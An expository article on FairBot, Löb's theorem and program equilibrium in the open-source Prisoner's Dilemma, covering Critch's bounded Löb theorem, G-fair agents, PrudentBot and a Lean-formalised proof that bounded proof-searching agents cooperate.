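# FairBot's Unbounded Proof Search and Cooperation Between Bounded Agents

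## FairBot and its unlimited search for proofs

FairBot is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program whose source code it can read. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

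The usual definition of FairBot puts no limit on the length of the proofs it may consider. A search through infinitely many proofs may never end, so a real computer running FairBot as defined might never output a move. How much of the cooperation depends on this idealisation is a question of both logic and game theory.

### Games between programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The row player's payoff comes first:

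| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Standard game theory therefore predicts that in a single round both players defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

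In an open-source game, the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs C or D. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player would earn more by submitting a different one. If U₁(p, q) is the first player's payoff when program p meets program q, this requires U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and likewise for the second player. Two programs that always defect still form an equilibrium, but cooperative equilibria now exist as well.

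The simplest of them dates to the 1980s, when J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

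CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, and LaVictoire and colleagues point out that the two would have defected against each other. Much smaller differences would also cause defection. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a game theorist, gives the example of an extra space in one file, or of one author writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if different, defect, else cooperate". Two people who want to cooperate this way have to agree on the exact code beforehand. A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent does, whatever its code looks like.

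### Proofs about proofs

FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent's behaviour in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA's sentences are only about numbers, but programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and a fixed numbering scheme turns each string into a number. Statements about programs and proofs can then be expressed as statements of arithmetic.

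One such statement is "some number encodes a PA proof of p", which logicians abbreviate □p. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, stresses that this differs from PA ⊢ p, which is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a proof of p exists. The sentence □p is in the language of PA and can appear as a line in a PA proof.

Löb's theorem says that if PA ⊢ □p → p, then PA ⊢ p. The sentence □p → p states that if PA proves p, then p is true, and by the theorem PA can prove this only for sentences p that it also proves. For example, if p is "0 = 1", then □p → p is equivalent to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states as the fact that no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency.

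Gödel's theorem in turn gives a short proof of Löb's. Suppose PA ⊢ □p → p, and add "not p" to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "not □p", the statement that PA has no proof of p. But PA lacks a proof of p exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do that. So adding "not p" to PA produces a contradiction, which means PA proves p.

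### Why two FairBots cooperate

Write X(Y) for the move that program X makes against program Y. FairBot's rule is:

FairBot(X) = C if PA ⊢ X(FairBot) = C, and FairBot(X) = D otherwise.

The rule mentions FairBot itself, which is no obstacle, since a standard construction lets a program refer to its own source code.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. If FairBot cooperates with X, there is a PA proof that X cooperates with FairBot, and if PA is sound, so that everything it proves about these programs is true, X does cooperate. What FairBot does against a copy of itself is far less obvious. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like an infinite regress, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit the rule.

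LaVictoire and colleagues settle the matter with a proof that does not require the programs to be identical. They consider two separately written versions, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. Reading the source code is enough to establish, inside PA, that □A → B and □B → A. If a proof exists that one program cooperates, the other one cooperates.
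2. Together these give (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed for a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Chaining the last two steps gives □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

So a proof that both cooperate exists, each program's search finds one, and both cooperate. The argument depends on which outcome the programs try to prove, not on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld remarked to Filan that C and D are only labels here, so if each program searched for a proof that the other outputs D, and output D on finding one, the same reasoning would show that both defect.

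This cooperation survives differences between the programs that would make CliqueBot defect. The two programs may use different languages or different numbering schemes. They may even search for proofs in different formal systems, so long as both systems prove everything in some common theory strong enough for the argument to work. In an extreme case, LaVictoire and colleagues show that two FairBots still cooperate when one uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

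The first proof is credited to Vladimir Slepnev, whose unpublished 2012 draft LaVictoire and colleagues cite. Slepnev had described the idea earlier, in *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), where two programs look for a proof that they both return the same value and cooperate if they find it. His programs searched only for proofs up to a length of 3^^^^3, a finite number far too large to write out in ordinary notation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, his 2013 announcement of the first version of the joint paper, LaVictoire also introduced FairBot as a search for proofs below "some large fixed length". The limit disappeared when the group moved from programs to provability logic, where □ means "has a proof", regardless of length.

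### What happens when the search has no limit

Suppose someone programs the unlimited definition literally. The program lists all PA proofs in order of length and checks whether each one proves that the opponent cooperates. If it finds such a proof, it returns C. The instruction to return D comes after the search.

CooperateBot ignores its input and always cooperates, so FairBot finds a short proof that it cooperates and stops. When two FairBots play each other, the proof of cooperation is longer, but Löb's theorem guarantees that it exists, so both programs find it and stop. DefectBot always defects, so if PA is sound, there is no proof that it cooperates. Against DefectBot, FairBot therefore checks proofs forever and never reaches the instruction to defect.

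FairBot's unlimited proof search runs forever against DefectBot, an opponent with a single line of code and no circularity. The search does end in circular cases. In the discussion under Slepnev's 2010 post, a commenter considered a program that searches for a proof that it will itself return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. The commenter predicted that without a length limit the obvious implementation would "fail to return at all". The prediction is wrong for that program, because Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists.

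The literal program can never output D against anyone, since it would first have to finish an infinite search. This undermines the equilibrium as well as the single match. FairBot is supposed to deter a player from switching to DefectBot because the switch brings mutual defection and a payoff of 1 instead of 2. If FairBot never moves, the match has no outcome and the switch has no payoff to compare. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out by requiring every program in the game to halt against every other. They also admit all programs that play a constant move, including DefectBot, and the literal FairBot does not qualify because it never halts against DefectBot. A referee could count a failure to move as defection, but would have to stop waiting at some point, which would put a limit on the search. Filan recalled entering a tournament of this kind whose rules disqualified any program that ran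 too long.

A cleverer search would not remove the difficulty. Oesterheld told Filan that provability is not decidable, which means that no algorithm can take an arbitrary sentence and always report, after finitely many steps, whether a proof exists. Finding a proof shows that a sentence is provable, but even a million failed attempts do not show that it is unprovable.

A human reader sees at once that FairBot's search against DefectBot is hopeless, but if PA is consistent, FairBot cannot prove this in PA and give up. PA does prove that DefectBot defects. To stop searching, however, FairBot would need a proof that PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that any one sentence has no proof in PA would prove that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

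The argument needs only the further assumption that PA is consistent. LaVictoire and colleagues write PA+1 for PA with this assumption added as an axiom. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the axiom. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot's search fails and that FairBot, read as a definition, defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire and colleagues call the distinction between PA and PA+1 "essential" and rely on it for PrudentBot, a relative of FairBot that also defects against CooperateBot.

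### The case for leaving out the limit

LaVictoire and colleagues knew all this and had reasons for working without a limit. Their agents are primarily formulas of arithmetic with one free variable. Inserting the number that encodes agent Y into the formula for agent X produces a sentence. X cooperates with Y if that sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false. Every such sentence is either true or false, so every match has an outcome. When FairBot plays DefectBot, the sentence is "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates", which is false, so FairBot defects. This definition doesn't involve running a program, so the problem of a search that never stops doesn't arise. When LaVictoire and colleagues describe agents as programs, they give them an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately answers whether a sentence has a proof.

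The truth of those sentences can be determined for a large class of agents, called modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's moves are provable. LaVictoire explains that simple tools give the outcome of a match between modal agents without any search through proofs. The tool here is Kripke semantics, which evaluates sentences at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sentence □p is true at a level if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every □p is true there.

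When two FairBots play each other, A is equivalent to □B and B to □A. Both are true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on upwards, so the FairBots cooperate. When FairBot plays DefectBot, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to □p, where p is the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". So "FairBot cooperates" is true at level 0 and false at every higher level. The value it settles on is the real outcome, so FairBot defects. PA can't prove that FairBot defects because it proves only what holds at all levels, including level 0, which represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. PA+1 can, because it proves what holds from level 1 up. As the level rises, any statement of the form □p can change from true to false but never back, so two agents with finitely many such statements between them reach their final values after finitely many steps.

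LaVictoire and colleagues report a Haskell program that computes these outcomes efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues note that Berns (2026) later formalised the modal agents, still with unlimited provability, in the proof assistant Lean.

So the self-cooperation theorem is sound, and an outside observer can quickly work out what the unlimited FairBot "does" against DefectBot. But this calculation works only for opponents that are modal agents, while a program in an open-source game has to respond to any source code it is given. The calculation also doesn't show how long the proofs are, and any real search depends on their length.

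The paper describes unlimited computing power as "primarily" a "conceptual simplification". It notes that versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proof lengths are "well-known among logicians", and leaves it to interested readers to use them to build a terminating version of every agent in the paper. With suitable limits, it says, all the theorems would still hold. It sketches one such agent, FiniteFairBot, which checks all proofs up to length N for one that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. The paper cautions that even the finite versions might need "intractably long computations", and that the theorems don't show this approach to decisions is practical, "only a demonstration that it is possible".

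That is a fair defence of the unlimited setting as a place to do mathematics, but it relies heavily on the bounded theorem, which was less firmly established than "well-known" suggests. Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012), a draft posted for comment, used a bounded version of Löb's theorem and left the space for its proof blank. He told a reader that it had taken him a while even to find a formulation that looked correct, though he also posted a tentative proof separately. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, the mathematician Andrew Critch recalled that several people had told him they expected bounded agents to cooperate, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was "a little suspicious". The logician Pavel Pudlák had proved related results about bounded consistency statements, but Critch found that they did not quite apply, because the agents' own definitions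 often mention the lengths of proofs about them.

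## Critch's reply: FairBot still cooperates with a limit on proof length

The obvious way to end an endless search is to stop it after a while. Critch (2016) defines FairBot_k, which has a limit on proof length, like the FiniteFairBot that LaVictoire and colleagues sketched:

FairBot_k(X) = C if "X(FairBot_k) = C" has a proof of at most k characters, and FairBot_k(X) = D otherwise.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) give code for the same program in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, where they call it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The program generates every string of up to k characters and passes each one to a proof checker. There are finitely many strings, so FairBot_k always halts, though it may take a very long time.

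FairBot_k can therefore defect against DefectBot, which the literal FairBot could not do. It searches the whole list, finds nothing and returns D. It is unexploitable for every value of k, for the same reason as FairBot. However, the limit means that FairBot_k can fail to prove true statements whose proofs are too long. With k = 10, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits in ten characters.

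FairBot_k's behavior against a copy of itself is harder to predict. As with the original FairBot, each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. A proof that traced these searches would have to describe a search for a proof that describes another search, and so on forever. Such a proof can't fit into k characters, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Induction on k doesn't help either, because what FairBot_k does against its copy doesn't depend on what versions with smaller limits do.

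The conclusion of this argument is false for every sufficiently large k, but most people find the argument convincing. Critch and colleagues informally polled about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After around five minutes of small-group discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would return D.

### Why Löb's theorem needs more than a length limit

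Let p be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". The source code shows that if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p is true, written □_k p → p. Löb's theorem requires the stronger premise □p → p. If p's only proofs were longer than k characters, FairBot_k would not find them.

Simply replacing □ with □_k in Löb's theorem produces a false statement. For any fixed k, PA proves □_k q → q for every sentence q, including false ones. For example, if q is "0 = 1", PA can check that none of the finitely many strings of up to k characters is a proof of q. PA therefore refutes □_k q, so it trivially proves □_k q → q. The modified theorem would then imply that PA proves 0 = 1.

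Critch avoids this by treating k as a parameter. The premise becomes a single statement about all k, which the system must prove in one finite proof. Checking strings case by case no longer works, because there are infinitely many cases. For "0 = 1", proving the general premise would require PA to prove that it has no contradiction of any length, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

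### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Let S be the proof system, PA or an extension of it. Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that sets the length limit. Write □_f(k) p(k) for "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters". The theorem is:

*Suppose S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k. If f(k) grows faster than E(O(lg k)), then there is a threshold k₂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k₂.*

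The premise only needs to hold from some value of k onwards. The term lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, roughly the number of binary digits in k, and O(lg k) stands for any quantity that stays below some constant multiple of lg k. To grow faster than E(O(lg k)), f(k) must eventually exceed E(c·lg k) for every constant c.

The proof expansion function E limits the length of a proof that another proof exists. If a sentence has a proof of n characters, S can prove that this proof exists using at most E(n) characters. The second proof has to encode the first and confirm, line by line, that each step is an axiom or follows from earlier steps. Critch expected E(n) to grow linearly with n because a computer can check proofs in realistic proof systems in time proportional to their length.

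Critch and colleagues also assume that S can express every computable function, write the number k in O(lg k) characters and introduce abbreviations partway through a proof. PA can express every computable function, and binary notation keeps the numbers short. Only the assumption about E takes much work to justify.

### The proof

The proof follows a standard proof of Löb's theorem, with a length attached to every step. It uses an auxiliary sentence ψ(k) and two further limits, g(k) for proofs of ψ(k) and h(k) for proofs that verify those proofs.

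1. The construction that lets a program refer to its own source code also works for sentences. It gives a ψ(k) for which S proves, for all k, that ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)). In words, ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. Combining it with the equivalence gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k). S has one fixed proof of the equivalence for all k, so stating it for a particular k costs only O(lg k) characters. Joining two proofs costs the sum of their lengths plus a small overhead. The new proof therefore has g(k) + O(lg k) characters.
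3. S can also verify the supposed proof of ψ(k). This gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ(k) with at most h(k) characters, where h(k) is about E(g(k)).
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k) with g(k) + h(k) + O(lg k) characters. For large k this is less than f(k). S can follow this reasoning for all large k at once, so it proves □_g(k) ψ(k) → □_f(k) p(k).
5. The premise of the theorem is □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). Chaining the two implications gives □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k). So S proves ψ(k) for all large k.
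6. S has now proved ψ(k) for all large k with a single proof, whose length N doesn't depend on k. Substituting a particular k costs O(lg k) characters, so ψ(k) has a proof of N + O(lg k) characters. If g grows faster than lg k, this is less than g(k) for large k. S can prove this too, which gives □_g(k) ψ(k), and with the implication in step 5 it gives p(k).

The proof uses the growth condition on f to choose g. Step 6 requires g(k) to eventually exceed every multiple of lg k, and step 4 requires E(g(k)) to stay below f(k). The condition ensures that some g meets both requirements.

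The regress argument fails because a proof of cooperation doesn't have to replay the search or describe its individual steps. Critch's proof uses only the fact that the programs will act on any sufficiently short proof. It expresses that fact with □_k, a formula whose length grows only with the number of digits in k.

### Applying the theorem to FairBot_k

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. S can prove this for all k from the source code, which gives the premise □_k p(k) → p(k). If E is linear, E(O(lg k)) is also O(lg k), and k grows much faster. So there is a threshold k₂ above which S proves p(k). If S is sound, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate for every k > k₂.

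The theorem doesn't cover smaller values of k, so it doesn't show where cooperation begins. When k is tiny, the two copies certainly defect, because no useful proof fits within the limit.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that the theorem might be correct but doubted that it applied to real programs. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Stevens argued that the threshold might be one of these extra numbers, in which case no FairBot_k that anyone could run would reach it.

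This objection seems mistaken. The existence of k₂ is a fact about S, established from outside S. k₂ is an ordinary number that depends on the fixed length N, the constants in the overheads, and the points at which one ordinary function overtakes another. FairBot_k checks finite strings of characters rather than working inside a model of PA, and above the threshold one of those strings is a proof of cooperation.

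### The journal version and a slip in the 2022 restatement

The journal version of the theorem is in Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Critch and colleagues explain that it allows E to be any increasing computable function, and that their 2022 statement is the special case in which E is linear. The condition on f then simplifies to f growing faster than O(lg k).

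However, the 2022 paper defines "grows faster" too weakly. Its definition requires only that f(k) eventually exceed c·lg k for *some* positive constant c, but the proof requires this for *every* positive c. The constants in step 6 depend on the proof system, so f must grow fast enough whatever their values.

With the weaker definition, the theorem would be false. Let p(k) be the false sentence "k ≠ k" and let f(k) be half of lg k, rounded down. Writing k in binary takes at least lg k characters, and a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, so p(k) never has a proof of at most f(k) characters. S can prove this for all k, so it can also prove □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). The weaker condition also holds, with c = 1/4. The theorem would then imply that S proves k ≠ k. This slip doesn't affect the paper's results about particular agents, because those results use f(k) = k or roughly k/2,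 and both eventually exceed every multiple of lg k.

### How large the limit might have to be

An example with invented constants gives a feel for the threshold. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of 1,000·lg k characters, joining the proofs in step 4 costs another 1,000·lg k, and E(n) = 10n. Verifying the proof of ψ(k) then takes 10,000·lg k characters. The resulting proof of cooperation has 12,000·lg k characters in total, and FairBot_k will find it if

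12,000·lg k < k.

At k = 100,000 the left side is about 199,000, so the proof is too long. The condition holds once k reaches about 212,400. At k = 1,000,000 the proof takes about 239,000 characters and fits easily. Raising the limit to 10¹² only doubles the proof's length, because lg k grows slowly, and the proof then takes up less than a millionth of the limit.

The outcome is much more sensitive to E, the number of characters needed to prove that a proof of a given length exists. If E grew exponentially, with E(n) = 2ⁿ, then verifying a proof of 1,000·lg k characters would take k¹⁰⁰⁰ characters, which is more than k for every k above 1. Critch's theorem would then not apply to FairBot_k, so it would not establish bounded cooperation.

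### A machine-checked proof without the assumption

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues removed the assumption about E for one concrete proof system. The system is PA with two extra constants, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Proof length is measured in symbols, with numbers written in binary. They used the proof assistant Lean to prove the bounded Löb theorem for this system and, from it, that two copies of FairBot_k, which they call DupocBot(k), cooperate for all sufficiently large k. Their version of the theorem concludes directly that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, so the search is certain to succeed.

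They prove that if a sentence has a proof of length n, the system can prove that it does, in a length bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. They do this without using abbreviations or assuming that E is linear. The proof of the theorem and of self-cooperation, assuming some such bound, takes about 23,000 lines of Lean, and the proof of the bound takes another 96,000. The whole development, which also covers many other programs, has about 159,000 lines.

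A polynomial bound suffices because the argument applies E only to very short proofs. The length of the proof that S has to verify is at most a fixed power of lg k. Raising that bound to the 16th power gives a larger power of lg k, and k eventually exceeds any power of lg k. A polynomial of degree 100 would also work, though it might raise the threshold considerably.

In the invented example, setting E(n) = n¹⁶ and leaving the other constants unchanged makes the condition roughly (1,000·lg k)¹⁶ < k, which first holds at a k of about 3 × 10⁸⁷. But this is a poor guide to where cooperation begins, because degree 16 is an upper bound that was convenient to prove, and the true E(n) could be close to linear, as Critch expected. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists for their system, but they don't compute it.

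Language-model agents wrote most of the Lean code, while the human authors designed the definitions and theorem statements. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each proof, accepts all of it with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A sceptical reader therefore doesn't need to check the 96,000 lines behind the polynomial bound. Apart from Lean and the underlying logic library, the result depends on ten definitions, including those of proof length, bounded provability and what it means for a program to play a move.

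## Which other agents cooperate under a proof limit

Two copies of FairBot_k are the easiest case because they have the same code and the same limit. In the unbounded theory, other agents also cooperate, including PrudentBot, which has a stricter condition for cooperating than FairBot. Critch and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to give every agent in that theory a bounded version. A limit changes little for FairBot and its close relatives, but PrudentBot's behaviour depends on how its designer sets the limits, and nobody yet knows what it does with the most obvious setting.

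### Cooperation between different programs

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that cooperation extends to any two agents that meet a condition he calls G-fairness. Let G be an increasing function. An agent A_k is G-fair if the proof system S proves, for every opponent X:

If "X(A_k) = C" has a proof of at most k + G(length of X) characters, then A_k(X) = C.

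A short enough proof that the opponent cooperates must be sufficient for A_k to cooperate. What A_k does when no such proof exists doesn't matter. CooperateBot therefore meets the condition trivially, so a G-fair agent need not be unexploitable. The theorem is:

*If G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair agents A_k and B_k there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above r.*

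The two agents may have different authors and different designs, and m and n may be far apart.

The allowance G(length of X) is needed because an opponent's code can be too long to fit in a proof within a fixed limit. Suppose FairBot_m has a limit of a million characters and meets FairBot_n, where n has two million binary digits and no shorter description. The code of FairBot_n contains n, so any sentence about FairBot_n is longer than a million characters, and so is any proof of that sentence. FairBot_m would defect even if FairBot_n would cooperate. Critch's theorem therefore covers a version of FairBot_k that searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

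Critch requires G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), where f(k) grows faster than E(O(lg k)) but more slowly than k. If the proof expansion function E is linear, f(k) = (lg k)² qualifies, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. An opponent with 1,000 characters of code then adds 7 million characters to the limit. The Lean proof bounds E by a polynomial of degree 16. If E were that large, f(k) = (lg k)¹⁷ would qualify, and with G(ℓ) = 7ℓ¹⁷ the same opponent would add 7 × 10⁵¹ characters.

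The proof uses one sentence to cover all the pairings. Let p(k) be "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k", and suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters.

1. Substituting particular values of m and n gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate. Its length is at most 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n characters, plus a constant.
2. The code of A_m contains m and the code of B_n contains n, so they have at least lg m and lg n characters. The condition on G then gives A_m a limit above m + 6f(n) and B_n a limit above n + 6f(m).
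3. For large k, both limits exceed the length in step 1. By G-fairness, both agents cooperate.
4. This holds for all m and n above k, so p(k) is true.

This argument works inside S for all large k at once, so S proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k). The bounded Löb theorem then gives p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Critch and colleagues found two more variants that cooperate. One of them, CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. A few more lines turn a proof that two such programs both cooperate into a proof of this conditional, so for large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with itself and with FairBot_k.

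The other variant is randomized. It looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. When two copies with a large proof limit k play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q = 0.95.

### An objection from causal decision theory

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. Critch applies the theory to a case where FairBot_m and FairBot_n run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. FairBot_m decides to cooperate once it has a proof that FairBot_n will cooperate, before FairBot_n prints anything, so FairBot_n's output can't affect FairBot_m's move. FairBot_n therefore seems to make a mistake by printing C, since D would apparently earn 3 points instead of 2.

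Critch replies that the better outcome, defecting while FairBot_m cooperates, is logically impossible because FairBot_m is unexploitable. A program that switched to D at the last moment would have different source code from FairBot_n. FairBot_m would have read that code, found no proof of cooperation, and defected.

This answers the objection for open-source games, where the program that moves is always the one the opponent read. The answer would fail if a player could break that rule. For example, someone who intercepted FairBot_n's output and changed C to D would earn 3 points, because FairBot_m's proof is about the source code, not the altered output.

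### Self-fulfilling defection

The bounded Löb theorem also applies to defection. Critch and colleagues define CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. It never exploits its opponent, since it defects only against programs that defect against it, but other programs can exploit it. A limit of 10 characters is too short for a proof that DefectBot defects, so CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and earns nothing.

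Two copies of CUPOD(k) defect against each other for all large k. The proof is the same as for two copies of FairBot_k, with D in place of C, so the self-fulfilling prediction is defection. Many readers had expected CUPOD(k) to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot_k, because it cooperates by default.

One of Critch and colleagues' examples was wrong for a similar reason. DIMCID(k), "defect if my cooperation implies defection", defects when it finds a proof that, if it cooperates, its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once k is large enough, even CooperateBot, which Critch and colleagues had said it cooperates with. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false, so a proof that DIMCID(k) defects is almost a proof of the conditional it searches for. Finding a proof of that conditional would make DIMCID(k)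 defect, so the prediction that it defects is self-fulfilling.

### When a prediction depends on a failed search

The bounded Löb theorem settles a match when a proof of the outcome would bring that outcome about. FairBot_k's match against CUPOD(k) is different because CUPOD(k) cooperates only if its own proof search fails, so FairBot_k would need a proof that CUPOD(k)'s search finds nothing.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot_k plays CUPOD(k), FairBot_k defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates. The natural argument is that the two programs are mirror images, so they should make opposite moves, and FairBot_k must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But they pointed out that this argument has a gap, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If the proof system treats C and D differently, a statement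 about cooperation might have a short proof while its mirror image has only a long one.

Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by making C and D interchangeable in the proof system they built for their Lean proof. Its axiom about the two moves doesn't fix which is 0 and which is 1, and they include it in both orders. Swapping C and D throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

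They also had to choose carefully how sentences refer to programs. If a sentence named a program by a plain code number, exchanging C and D would leave the number unchanged, and the sentence would still be about the original program. They therefore give each program and its mirror image a shared code number and use the order of the two move constants to tell them apart. With this system they proved that FairBot_k defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates for every k, not just for large k.

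The sentence "CUPOD(k) cooperates with FairBot_k" is thus true for every k, but it never has a proof of k symbols or fewer, because FairBot_k would have found it. S also has no single proof of the sentence for all k, since substituting a large k would give a proof short enough for FairBot_k to find. Duclaux and colleagues' argument avoids this problem by relying on the soundness of S, which S cannot prove about itself.

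The following program shows why it can be hard to prove that a proof search will fail. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system the search must fail. The program therefore defects, but no proof of this fits within k symbols.

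### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 points, although it could safely defect and earn 3. LaVictoire and his co-authors designed PrudentBot to take the extra point. It cooperates with X only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can also verify that PA+1 has this proof. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to cooperating if PA proves that FairBot cooperates, so Löb's theorem gives mutual cooperation, as it does for two FairBots. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy for the same reason, but it would not if the DefectBot check used PA instead of PA+1.

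Critch's theorem on G-fair agents does not cover PrudentBot, because a proof that the opponent cooperates is not enough to make PrudentBot cooperate. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since constructed one, PrudentBot(k), which runs both searches in S with the same limit k. It always halts, is unexploitable, and defects against CooperateBot. It is not yet known whether PrudentBot(k) cooperates with FairBot_k, or even with a copy of itself.

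### The bounded consistency problem

To cooperate with FairBot_k, PrudentBot(k) needs a proof of at most k symbols that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot_k would then cooperate with DefectBot. So a proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot can be extended, with a few more lines, into a proof that S has no proof of a contradiction of length up to about k.

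Con_S(n) is the statement that no proof in S of length up to n derives a contradiction. S can prove this for any particular n by checking finitely many strings. The bounded consistency problem is whether S has a proof of Con_S(n) that is only about n symbols long. If it doesn't, PrudentBot(k) and FairBot_k defect against each other, and so do two copies of PrudentBot(k).

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about the length of these proofs. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that they need at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Pudlák later raised the lower bound to about n/log² n for proof systems with a rule for naming an object that is known to exist.

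Pudlák also proved that the shortest proofs are at most polynomial in n for many theories, including PA. A proof of length n can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and the theory can define truth for those formulas. It can then prove that every line of such a proof is true, so none is a contradiction. This avoids checking every string, which would take exponentially long. For theories with finitely many axioms, and with the naming rule, he lowered the upper bound to a constant times n. This linear bound does not cover PA, because PA has infinitely many axioms.

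These bounds are too far apart to settle PrudentBot(k)'s behaviour. For n = 1,000,000, that behaviour depends on whether the shortest proof has more or fewer than about a million symbols. The lower bound is about 2,500 symbols, ignoring constant factors, and even a linear upper bound would allow 10 million if its constant were 10.

### The pairings settled so far

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program paired with itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairings. The outcomes of the other 9 depend on whether a proof that some search fails is short enough to fit within the limit. Each of these 9 pairings involves FairBot_k or CIMCIC(k), and that program defects against a cooperating opponent if the proof is too long.

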